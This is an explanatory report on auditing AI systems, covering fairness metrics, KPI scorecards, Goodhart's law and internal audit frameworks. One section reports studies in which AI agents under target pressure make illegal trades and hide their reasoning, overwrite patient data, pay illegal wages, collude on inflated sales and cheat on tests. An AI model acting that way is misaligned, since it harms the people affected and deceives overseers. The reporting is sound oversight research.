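Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, matches job seekers to vacancies. An analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst draws up a shortlist for the employer to choose from. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022. An EU research project funded the work and the agency cooperated, so the study was close to an external audit.

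Women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. These figures imply that women's hiring rate was about 0.93 of men's, which would pass by my own scorecard standards. But analysts shortlisted women less often than men for the more desirable jobs. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, they shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. For full-time jobs, the rates were 9.00% and 11.87%, a ratio of 0.758. For low-paid and part-time jobs, the ratios were slightly above 1.

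A review of overall results would have missed this. The "bottom line" clause in the US guidelines encourages such reviews, because under it agencies don't usually expect employers to check the separate steps of a hiring process if the overall results look fair. In Barcelona, the data on overall results were also the weakest, because the agency doesn't systematically record what happens after it hands over a shortlist.

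An impact ratio can't detect that a group is missing from the data, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate. Adults aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but the agency's data contain none. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them while cleaning the data.

The audit found where the disparity arose but couldn't establish the cause. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did or which keywords they used. The data had no information on qualifications, and 24% of records lacked gender. Because the same candidate can appear in many pairings, the results are somewhat less certain than half a million entries would suggest.

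The trend depends on whether the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates is measured as a difference or a ratio. Between 2017 and 2022 the difference shrank from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%. That fall by itself would halve the difference and leave the ratio of women's rate to men's unchanged. If the overall rates lie midway between men's and women's, the ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. Women's relative position therefore probably improved, but less than the change in percentage points suggests. Galdón-Clavell leaves open whether the process became fairer or the mix of candidates and vacancies changed.

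### What poor data does to a fairness estimate

Outside auditors often have to work with whatever data a company will give them. Zaccour and colleagues simulated the consequences using records of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia and 221,702 people on low incomes in New York. They trained a model on 70% of each dataset and calculated racial gaps from the rest. Then they degraded the auditor's data and checked whether the estimates were still accurate.

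Small samples could reverse the result. When the reoffending model flagged Black people more often by 7 percentage points, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500 showed a gap in the opposite direction. Missing inputs tended to hide bias. When the auditor ran a highly biased model without some of its important inputs, the measured gap shrank towards zero. Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, gave the worst results. It understated every real disparity, and one of the four generators made all the models appear unbiased.

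An auditor can also work from simple totals, receiving only counts of right and wrong predictions for each group. A form of differential privacy adds random noise to these counts to hide whether a particular person is in the data. A setting called ε controls the noise, and the average error in each count is 1/ε people, or 2 people at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 0.05. With more than 5,000 people, estimates were reliable even at ε = 0.05, while a sample of 1,000 needed about 0.5. A company could publish such counts routinely without releasing anyone's records or its model.

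Totals alone can be useful evidence. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only totals when it investigated the tax authority's algorithm for detecting childcare-benefit fraud, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But totals can't show why a gap exists, and they cover only the groups that somebody decided to count.

Internal auditors lose their advantage in access over external auditors if a privacy team gives them a trimmed or synthetic copy of the records. Even with full access, they can have too few records from a small group to measure fairness reliably.

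### Explanation, complaints and correction

Equal rates are compatible with treating individuals badly. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, imagines a hiring tool that recommends each group equally often but gives applicants no way to correct its mistakes. Ahn argues that people whom an algorithm wrongs must be able to learn the reason, complain, get a correction and, if necessary, receive compensation. An organisation could track much of this, along with privacy, using indicators such as these:

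| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation rate | Rejections with a specific reason sent on time | All rejections |
| Explanation accuracy | Explanations that hold up when a tester changes the stated factor and re-runs the case | All explanations tested |
| Complaint rate | Rejections that led to a complaint | All rejections |
| Reversal rate | Complaints that changed the decision | All complaints decided |
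| Timely correction | Wrong decisions corrected within 30 days | All decisions found wrong at least 30 days ago |
| Timely privacy response | Requests to see or delete data answered by the deadline | All requests whose deadline has passed |
| Unjustified data | Personal data fields with no recorded purpose | All personal data fields held |

Explanation accuracy should be measured separately because a reason can be specific and prompt but still wrong. For example, Barach's auditing method produces plain-language reasons from a simple model fitted to the hiring tool's scores, so a reason can accurately describe the simple model but not the tool.

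The same method is also used to find individuals a tool has harmed, which group measures can't do. It sets a person's sex, race and related inputs to the advantaged group's values, re-scores the case, and flags it if the decision changes. On census data, with high income standing in for a job offer, checking 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% when reviewers used group membership instead. But Barach counts people as harmed only if this same calculation changes their result. The method would miss bias that works through inputs nobody listed.

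A low complaint rate is weak evidence that decisions are good, because many people don't know that they can complain, or that software rejected them. Suppose a tool rejects 10,000 people, 200 of them (2%) complain, and the company reverses 50 of those decisions. An auditor then checks a random 400 of the 9,800 rejections that drew no complaint and finds 20 errors, or 5%. That suggests about 490 wrong rejections went unchallenged, so complaints revealed only about 9% of the errors.

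The median correction time, like the median time to revoke an agent's credentials, is misleading if it leaves out open cases. If the company corrects 30 of the 50 wrong decisions within ten days and the other 20 are still waiting after three months, the median for completed cases is at most ten days. The share corrected within 30 days, 60%, better reflects what the applicants experienced.

Privacy and fairness indicators can also conflict. The easiest way to reduce the share of unjustified data is to delete fields, and race and sex are obvious candidates. An organisation that wants to keep measuring fairness should record this as its reason for holding those fields and restrict who can see them.

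### Judging human oversight

Some duties are hard to measure, such as an employer's promise that a competent person will consider every automated rejection. Logs can show that a reviewer clicked "confirm" after eight seconds, and the override rate shows how often reviewers disagreed with the tool, but neither shows whether they thought about the case. To find out, someone has to read files, watch reviewers at work and ask them to explain their decisions. Some scholars cited by Zaccour and colleagues object to fairness metrics more generally, arguing that defining fairness mathematically confuses a policy problem with a technical one and does not address the causes of discrimination.

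Defenders of measurement reply that organisations tend to neglect duties they don't measure. Zaccour and colleagues add that even simple metrics force people to define "fair" and can expose disparities that would otherwise go unnoticed. Barcelona Activa fits the argument. It kept no record of why analysts included or excluded anyone and had no means of noticing a pattern, so it's hard to see how it could have corrected a problem. But a single case can't show that measuring oversight would have improved it.

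Auditors can measure part of the quality of oversight. An auditor could mix 40 invented applicants, each with a plainly wrong recommendation, into the reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers correct only 10, oversight is failing, whatever the logs contain. The auditor would still need to talk to the reviewers to find out why, because they may lack time or information, or be afraid to contradict the tool. Ahn would also keep minimum rights out of any weighted score, so that a tool with no working appeal is ruled out before anyone compares its accuracy with the alternatives.

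## Setting targets and scorecards, and how they are gamed

A company that counts its hiring tool's wrong rejections still has to decide how many are too many, and who will do something about it. Besides the formula, data source, owner and target that every KPI has, it needs a baseline, an alarm level, a reporting interval and an agreed response. Meng (2026), in *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres*, likewise treats a metric as auditable only if it comes with a reporting frequency and a threshold. Suppose an auditor re-checks 400 random rejections every month. The full KPI might look like this:

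- baseline: 5% of rejections were wrong, on average, over the past six months
- target: 3% by the end of the year
- alarm level: more than 8% in any month
- owner: the head of recruitment
- reporting interval: monthly
- required response: within two working days of an alarm, the owner stops automatic rejections for the affected jobs and has people re-check the past month's

The alarm level has to allow for chance. If the true error rate stays at 5%, a monthly sample of 400 contains 20 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. An alarm set at 6% would therefore go off by chance about one month in seven. An alarm set at 8% would go off by chance in fewer than 1% of months, and would still catch a doubling of the error rate about nine times in ten.

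Targets have to allow for chance too. If each position attracts 100 men and 100 women, and the tool recommends 30% of both on average, about three positions in ten will have an impact ratio below 0.8 by luck alone. If the target is at least 0.8 for every position, the data team could meet it only by tampering. A better version counts a position as failing only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is too large to put down to chance. A fair tool would fail that test in about 5% of positions, so 5% is a reasonable target, as long as somebody still investigates each failure.

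### A scorecard for a hiring tool

The scorecard below is for one tool that screens applicants for many jobs. The figures are illustrative.

| Indicator | Baseline → target | Alarm level | Owner, interval | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in a random check (outcome) | 5% → 3% | Above 8% | Head of recruitment, monthly | Most people whom the tool wrongly rejects never complain |
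| Positions with adverse impact by sex (outcome) | 11% → 5% | Above 20% | Head of data science, quarterly | A ratio pooled across jobs can hide a biased one |
| Wrong decisions corrected within 30 days (outcome) | 60% → 95% | Below 50% | Head of applicant support, monthly | A late correction may come after the job has gone |
| Availability (outcome) | 99.7% → 99.9% | Below 99.5% | Head of IT, monthly | Applicants may miss deadlines during an outage |
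| Planted errors that reviewers catch (control) | 80% → 90% | Below 70% | Head of recruitment, quarterly | Reviewers may be approving everything |
| Applicants with no recorded sex (risk) | 20% → 10% | Above 30% | Privacy officer, monthly | The fairness figures cover fewer people as this rises |
| Population stability index (risk) | 0.04, no target | Above 0.2 | Head of data science, monthly | It can warn of trouble before outcomes are known |
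| Positions audited in the past year (process) | 40% → 100% | Below 30% | Head of internal audit, quarterly | It shows how many jobs nobody has checked |
| Findings fixed on time and re-tested (process) | 70% → 95% | Below 60% | Chief operating officer, quarterly | An audit that leads to no repair has changed nothing |

The stability index has an alarm level but no target, because a change in who applies is not the data team's failure and nobody should try to suppress it. Owners are responsible for improving the figures, but they shouldn't collect all of them. For example, the head of recruitment shouldn't choose which rejections the auditor re-checks. A refund agent would need a different scorecard, with unauthorised actions near the top.

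### When every process indicator reads 100%

Many scorecards include three process indicators: the share of the company's AI systems listed in its inventory, the share of those systems audited, and the share of findings fixed on time. Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *SCOR*, propose similar indicators for groups of organisations that develop AI together. Their targets are that all partners adopt a shared ethical charter, more than 90% of staff complete training on it, and every high-risk project goes through an ethics review. Torkestani and Mansouri have not yet piloted the scheme.

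Suppose a company lists all 40 of its AI systems in an inventory, audits all 40, and fixes all 60 findings by their deadlines. The company scores 100% on all three indicators, but one of the systems, a hiring tool, still rejects suitable women as it did before the audit. The auditors checked whether the tool had a written fairness policy, found that it had none, and closed the finding when someone wrote one.

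The inventory figure, like a hospital's register of AI agents, also leaves out unregistered systems. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that machine identities, which include AI agents, service accounts and access tokens, outnumber human ones in businesses by more than 80 to 1. A company can estimate how many systems are missing by checking an independent source, such as supplier invoices. If the invoices show 30 AI systems and only 20 of them are in the inventory, the inventory covers about two-thirds of the total, assuming registered and unregistered systems are equally likely to appear on an invoice. A company with 40 systems in its inventory would then have about 60 in all. The real number is probably higher, because free tools leave no invoices.

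Torkestani and Mansouri would take a small number of reported charter breaches, all of them remedied, as a sign of strong compliance. But any low incident count depends on how hard people looked for incidents. Process indicators are most useful when they are low. A company that has audited 30% of its systems knows that 70% are unchecked, but it could learn little from a figure of 100% about how any of them behave.

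### How an overall score hides a failure

Boards often want one number. In *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026), which describes software for monitoring language models, the overall compliance score is a weighted average:

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where $s_i$ is the score from 0 to 1 on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.4, and availability, privacy and fairness have 0.2 each. Tool A scores 0.95, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30. Tool B scores 0.80 on everything.

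$$S_A = 0.380 + 0.198 + 0.190 + 0.060 = 0.828 \qquad S_B = 0.80$$

Tool A wins despite its very low fairness score. A model can score zero on a criterion weighted at 10% and still total 0.90 if it scores full marks on the others. Dussert proposes setting a minimum score for each criterion and rejecting any model that misses one, whatever its total. A minimum of 0.7 would exclude Tool A. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) likewise proposes separate gates, so that high accuracy can't make up for weak human control.

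The weights are often arbitrary. Meng scored the gaps in guidance on ten requirements for child-centred AI, then re-ranked them 5,000 times with random weights. The average rank correlation with the original order was 0.56, where 1 means an identical order. This implies that roughly a fifth of pairs changed order. Minimum levels don't depend on weights, but they still require sound measurement. The small language models that Dussert tested as judges agreed with the reference answers only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, so a minimum level based on such scores would reject some good systems and pass some bad ones.

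### Goodhart's law and its forms

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

The usual wording of Goodhart's law is too sweeping, since many targets do some good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the result depends on how far the measure can deviate from the goal. If very large discrepancies are fairly common, the highest scores come mostly from those discrepancies, and pursuing such scores can be harmful.

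This can happen without any cheating. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Similarly, if a company tests 20 hiring tools and buys the top scorer, that tool's score will tend to reflect some luck as well as quality. In AI governance, people can also manipulate the figure deliberately.

Firms can choose favourable data or test periods. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a figure in 12 rounds, only some of which an auditor checks. In one version, the firm calculates the figure in five different ways each round and reports the highest result. If the five results vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the reported figure is about 4.7 points too high on average, even if each calculation is defensible.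 In another version, the firm reports the figure from two rounds earlier, so any decline appears two rounds late.

A company can also narrow the definition of what counts. If it has audited 15 of its 20 high-risk systems, its audit rate is 75%. If it relabels the five unaudited systems as "decision support", so that they no longer count as high-risk, the rate becomes 100%. A subtler method is to shrink the sample. An auditor checking a reported rate of 40% against the true rate must allow for a sampling error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and nearly 10 with 100. An exaggeration of 5 points that would be noticeable with 1,000 cases could therefore pass as sampling error with 100.

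Staff can mark an audit finding as closed without repairing the system. Closed findings are normally a fair sign of repairs, because a finding is usually closed after someone fixes the problem, but closing it doesn't cause the fix. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this kind of failure, in which changing the proxy has no effect on the goal, as "causal" Goodhart. An auditor can check for this by re-running the original test on a sample of closed findings.

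Finally, a figure can improve while the behaviour it is meant to measure stays the same. A hiring tool could raise its impact ratio by recommending extra women at random, and managers could then reject them at interview. *AI Deployment Authorisation* gives the example of classifiers that developers tune to pass a test of equal selection rates but which still discriminate through inputs that stand in for a person's group.

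### What AI agents do to meet a target

AI agents can game targets too. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 worked as a trading agent under pressure from its managers. The model made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasoning from them.

A later, larger study, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 models in 40 scenarios in which a KPI conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualified. One model, Minimax-M2.7, treated the other 25 patients' lab results as probable typing errors and overwrote them. Violation rates ranged from 0% of runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

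When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own violations, the models rated about 83% of them unethical, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the violations. The agents also broke rules without a direct order to hit the target. Across all the models, about 34% of runs broke a rule when the prompt demanded the result, and 29% did when it only mentioned the stakes. But every scenario had a KPI, so these figures don't measure how often the agents would have misbehaved without one. AI judges also did all the scoring, and no human checked it.

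Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, compared fixed and rising return targets. Eight models managed an investment portfolio for 30 periods, with a legal limit on how much they could put into one asset. The target stayed fixed in half of the trials and rose every ten periods in the rest. No model broke the limit when the target was fixed. In the rising-target trials, all eight complied for the first ten periods, but then the target exceeded what any legal trade could achieve, and the average violation rate rose from 0% to 87.5%.

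In a similar test on wages, the cost target eventually fell below the legal minimum wage, and five of the eight models paid illegal wages while three refused. Orders to break a rule can be easier to resist than targets. In separate one-off tests, all eight models refused when a user asked them to exceed the investment limit, but two exceeded it more than 90% of the time when they were only given a target return. Because the jump in violations is sudden, an alarm that relies on a gradual rise will go off too late.

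*CoffeeBench* (2026), from Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA, has AI agents run six firms in a simulated coffee market. The researchers saw no misconduct when the agents simply tried to maximise profit. They then gave the two coffee roasters a revenue target of $20,000 and threatened to replace them if they missed it. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, the two firms sold each other coffee at inflated prices in all three runs. In one run, each sold the other 30 kg at $1,000 per kg, about 60 times the market price, and booked $30,000 of revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5, running the second roaster under the same target, refused such trades every time.

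Pressure to finish a task can also lead agents to break rules, even without a numerical target. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule in an internal document. Telling the agents to keep going until they were done raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6%. In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool.

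Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Most worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

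Both the scoring rule and examples of accepted cheating led agents to cheat. When agents working alone read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. In a later experiment with the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, adding one accepted cheat to the team's record raised cheating from 44% to 96%. Most of the experiments used this model, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test in all of them.

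*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined whether trading agents misled others more when their revenue was falling, and found no detectable effect. The odds ratio was 0.85, but its 95% interval ran from 0.28 to 2.45, so the odds of misleading others could have more than doubled or fallen by more than half. Falling revenue is also a milder pressure than a target the agent can't legally meet. Together, the experiments are good evidence that impossible targets can make some agents break rules, but weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary targets.

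### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

The best-supported measures for AI agents are simple ones, such as setting targets that an agent can reach legally, as in the fixed-target trials of Ling and colleagues, and putting the rule in the instructions. Lee and colleagues found that agents under pressure to finish broke a rule 43.6% of the time when it was in a document, but 8.5% of the time when the user stated it.

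A warning may help too. In *CoffeeBench*, adding one sentence saying that an auditor would review every transaction ended the inflated trades, as did adding a sentence prohibiting them. But each condition had only three runs, and zero in three is compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. The revenue target was also still a bad one, since the agents kept pursuing it by selling coffee below cost. With the audit warning, the first roaster went from a profit of $187 to a loss of $2,065.

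Catching a cheat after it has been accepted is less effective than catching it before. In Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were given a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not yet show the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it did. Vaid therefore recommends hidden tests that code must pass before acceptance, but did not try this approach in the experiments.

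Support for undisclosed checks comes mainly from simulation and arithmetic. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a firm that knows the audit schedule reports honestly in those rounds and exaggerates in the others, so the auditor sees no gap at all. Keeping a random schedule private removes this perfect disguise. If an auditor secretly picks four months out of 12 and the firm exaggerates in three, the chance that the auditor checks at least one of the three is

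$$1 - \frac{\binom{9}{4}}{\binom{12}{4}} = 1 - \frac{126}{495} \approx 75\%$$

The company can still announce that checks will happen, which preserves the deterrent, and conceal only when.

Rotating the test sample follows the same logic, since developers can't tune a system to cases they haven't seen. None of these experiments tested rotation, though. It also makes trends harder to read, because the score can change when only the questions have changed. Keeping part of the sample fixed would help with this. A minimum sample size, which Burnat and Davidson propose, would make it harder to hide an exaggeration in a small sample.

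Paired indicators are also untested here, and the choice of pair matters. *CoffeeBench* shows how one trick can inflate both revenue and profit. Under loose accounting rules, two roasters sold each other 1 kg of coffee for $12,000, and each booked almost all of it as profit because the coffee it had bought stayed on the books at the same price. A good pair consists of indicators that the same trick can't improve together, such as findings closed on time and closed findings that fail a re-test. Tightening the accounting rules worked better. When the simulation revalued stock at market prices, the number of runs with inflated trades fell from 6 of 12 to 1 of 12. But the two GPT-6 Astra agents then started to manipulate the market price used for the revaluation.

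The case for keeping pay separate from self-reported figures rests more on common sense than on evidence about AI. Torkestani and Mansouri suggest tying executives' KPIs to ethical outcomes, which could work if someone outside the executive's department measures the outcomes. Otherwise, a bonus rewards gaming as much as improvement. The closest experiment, *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), tested whether AI audit agents would yield when a superior or the client challenged them. They yielded in 13% of trials with a neutral message, but in only 3.5% when the challenger hinted at a career reward, apparently because they took the hint as a threat to their independence. Most studies of human auditors suggest that such incentives make yielding more likely, so this result doesn't show that staff bonuses are safe.

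## How an internal audit of an AI system is carried out

Staff who want a scorecard to look good can report favourable data or close findings without fixing anything. An internal audit can catch this because colleagues who don't run the system examine the evidence themselves. Current practice largely resembles SMACTR, a framework that Raji and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, published in 2020. It is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection.

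Raji and colleagues' framework borrows from auditing in aerospace, medical devices and finance. It is meant for use before launch, when a company can still abandon a product. They illustrated it with an imaginary consultancy with two clients. One wants photo booths that take a picture when people smile, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

### The five stages

In scoping, the auditors determine what the system is for and who it could harm. They start from the product team's requirements document and the company's stated principles, look for similar products elsewhere, and barely examine the system itself. They then write an ethical review of the intended use with help from independent experts and people from marginalised groups, and prepare a social impact assessment. The most common failure is a scope that is too narrow. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The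 emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, found that audits concentrate on bias, privacy and explainability, and that auditors rarely speak to the public.

During mapping, auditors find out how the system was developed and who works on it. They read existing design records and interview engineers and managers, because decisions that each look sensible can cause problems together. They then produce a list of the people involved, a map of the development process, an overview of the system's parts and a report on the interviews. Auditors often mistakenly examine only the model at this stage. According to research cited in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

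In artefact collection, the auditors use a checklist to gather documents that the product team should already have. Two important ones are the model card, which describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from and what is in it. For the smile detector, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. If documents are missing, as they often are, the auditors can write them or make the team do so, but a document written afterwards may make the decisions look more deliberate than they were.

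In testing, the auditors try to make the system fail. They use the list of risks from the mapping stage to choose inputs, such as two family profiles that differ only in a detail associated with race. They record the results and make a chart rating each risk as high, medium or low according to its severity and likelihood. Raji and colleagues suggest estimating likelihood from how often a failure occurs in these tests. This can overstate the likelihood, because testers choose inputs to provoke failures. A smile detector that fails on 30 of 100 faces chosen to confuse it could fail far less often in a shopping centre.

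In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage. With the engineers, they write a plan to reduce the risks. They also write a summary report and compile a design history file, which lets someone reconstruct the key decisions later. For the photo booth, the plan might be to retrain the model on more varied faces and switch the automatic trigger off by default. For the child-abuse tool, the right decision might be to cancel the project. A common difficulty is that nobody has said what result would be good enough. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this problem for unequal error rates but do not set a threshold.

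A later framework by Kim and colleagues adds a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each role, a rubric for grading how mature the work is, and a template for the report. They tried these materials on two real systems, a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They designed the process for outside auditors but say a company's own staff can use it too. Their early tests suggest that the process is usable and finds problems, but they did not test whether better processes make systems behave better.

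*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* adds the connections between components, between a system and its surroundings, and between separate systems. Good evidence on such methods is still scarce. Of the 58 documents in the review, 65.5% proposed or conceptualised an auditing approach instead of applying an existing one.

### Ranking what could go wrong

The risk list from the mapping stage comes from failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, which engineers have long used for aircraft and medical devices. A team takes each part of a system, asks how it could fail and what would follow, and scores every failure. In a common version, the team gives scores from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies them. Here are invented scores for a hiring tool that uses online games:

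| Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions cost applicants a few minutes | 3 | 8 | 7 | 168 |
| Timed games mark down people with a hand tremor | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| An outage stops people from finishing before the deadline | 6 | 4 | 1 | 24 |

The unclear instructions rank above a fault that could make disabled people lose jobs, because the scores put harms in order without measuring how much worse one is than another. Losing a job may be a hundred times worse than losing five minutes, but its score is only three times as high, 9 against 3. Changing one score can also change the ranking. If one team member persuades the others to raise the likelihood of the tremor problem to 3, its product rises to 216 and it moves to the top.

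The product can also fall without any reduction in harm. Suppose the company adds an alarm that cuts the tremor problem's score for difficulty of detection from 8 to 2. The product drops from 144 to 36, but the games still mark down the same people until someone responds to the alarm. A safer rule is to test every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product, and use the product only to rank the rest.

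Even a well-ranked list of failures contains only those somebody thought of. Raji and colleagues note that critics say purely risk-based governance cannot anticipate the most profound effects of new technology, so they recommend adding open "what if" questions.

### One finding from start to finish

Suppose the auditors decide to test the timed games, which the company uses to screen applicants for accounts jobs. They take recordings of 200 applicants whom the tool recommended, add a fifth of a second to every click, and have the tool score the recordings again. Nothing else about the applicants has changed, but 62 of them lose their recommendation. The written finding might look like this:

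| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Company policy forbids scoring abilities that the job doesn't need. Before the test, the auditors set a limit of 2% changed recommendations |
| Condition | The delay changed 62 of 200 recommendations (31%) |
| Evidence | The recordings, the test script and the exact version of the model |
| Cause | Two of the 12 games score response time |
| Consequence | Suitable people with a tremor or arthritis may miss out on jobs |
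| Grade | High |
| Owner and deadline | Head of data science, 30 days |

The auditors state the cause so that the team repairs the right thing, and they include enough evidence for someone else to repeat the test. In this company, a "critical" grade would stop the tool immediately, while "high" allows 30 days for the repair and "medium" allows 90. The auditors choose "high" because the company can offer an untimed version of the games from the next day. They should set the grade themselves, because an owner who could lower it could also extend the deadline.

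On day 24 the data team removes response time from the scoring, retrains the model and reports the problem as fixed. The auditors repeat the test on 600 new recordings, because the team could have tuned the model to the old ones. Four recommendations change (0.7%). The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 1.7%, so the repair meets the 2% limit even after allowing for chance.

Changing one input can alter how a model uses all the others, so the auditors also re-run the earlier fairness tests. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the new model recommends 50% of the men and 38% of the women. The impact ratio has fallen from 0.92 to 0.76, so the finding stays open. A second repair passes both tests on day 45, and the finding is listed on the scorecard as 15 days late.

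The auditors then check whether the company's other models use the same two games, and schedule a repeat test for three months later. If the company had decided not to fix the problem, a named executive should have signed that decision and set a date to reconsider it. Raji and colleagues' framework includes a remediation plan but no rules for grading findings or retesting repairs, so each organisation has to write its own.

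### AstraZeneca's audit

The most detailed public account of an AI audit inside a company is *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022), a study of the drug maker AstraZeneca. The researchers followed the company for 12 months, joined its weekly meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca had published ethical principles for AI in November 2020 and wanted to know how far its staff had adopted them. It commissioned an outside professional services firm to carry out the audit in late 2021, and its internal audit department coordinated the work.

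The auditors reviewed the company's overall rules for AI, then examined selected projects more closely. They relied on interviews and sample documents, and didn't review code or datasets or test any models. One participant said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, roughly a full-time year for one person. About four full-time staff also spent 2020 and 2021 putting the company's AI governance into practice.

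Deciding what counted as AI was one of the main difficulties. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians didn't want new rules for methods they had used for years. The company settled on a list of examples instead of a definition. An ordinary statistical test during data analysis was out of scope, but an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial was in scope.

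AstraZeneca also had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to identify projects for closer review. This would have allowed managers to put forward their best work, though Mökander and Floridi don't report that anyone abused it. Departments understood risk differently, with research staff tending to think of patients and commercial staff of money and contracts. Neither the company nor the auditors could fully see the training data for systems bought from suppliers.

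The audit changed what people at the company did even before it began. Managers talked to their teams about the principles, and departments set up procedures so that they would have something to show. This fits the idea that organisations improve because they expect a review. But the changes were in governance work, and some staff worried that preparing for the audit was taking too much attention.

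The study can't show whether AstraZeneca's AI became safer or fairer. Mökander and Floridi state that they did not try to measure effects on how AI systems behave. They had no outcome indicator to compare before and after the audit, and no unaudited company to compare with AstraZeneca. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral research, through a studentship that the university administered.

In *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, a follow-up written with AstraZeneca employees, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) list measuring results as one of four main challenges. They suggest that KPIs in AI governance serve mainly to start debates that influence design, not to judge whether a system is "ethical". Such debates may well be useful, but finding out whether they improved the system still requires measuring it.

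### What auditors say about their work

Schiff and colleagues cover more organisations in less depth. They interviewed 34 people who audit AI or oversee such audits, from 23 organisations in seven countries. Only five of the organisations did internal audits. The other 18 audited for clients, so the results mainly describe commissioned audits. The interviews took place between April and August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and practice may have changed since.

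Audits followed the same three steps as financial audits: planning, performing and reporting. Raji and colleagues' stages fit within these steps. Scoping and mapping belong to planning, artefact collection and testing to performing, and reflection to reporting. The documents varied widely between audits, even when auditors started with a standard template. Auditors put much more effort into identifying risks than into measuring them, and less still into reducing them.

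Many auditors had no specific measure of success, and some said they hadn't thought about one. Others counted a finished report, a client who acted on the recommendations, or an improved indicator as success. One auditor said that removing 20 inputs from a client's model and adjusting its settings greatly reduced its disparate impact. This kind of improvement is relevant to whether audits make AI more trustworthy, but it is a single anecdote from an auditor describing their own work.

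Reports almost always stayed inside the client company, which limits what outsiders can learn from them. Auditors mostly dealt with technical staff, managers and specialists in risk or law. Many clients lacked lists of their models or records of the data used in them, and auditors spent much of their time persuading clients to create these. Audits may therefore improve documentation even if the models stay the same.

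### When the supplier changes the model

An audit describes a system as it was on the day of the test. A company that runs its own model decides when the model changes, but if it pays for access to a supplier's language model, the supplier can alter or retire that model at any time. Even so, New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

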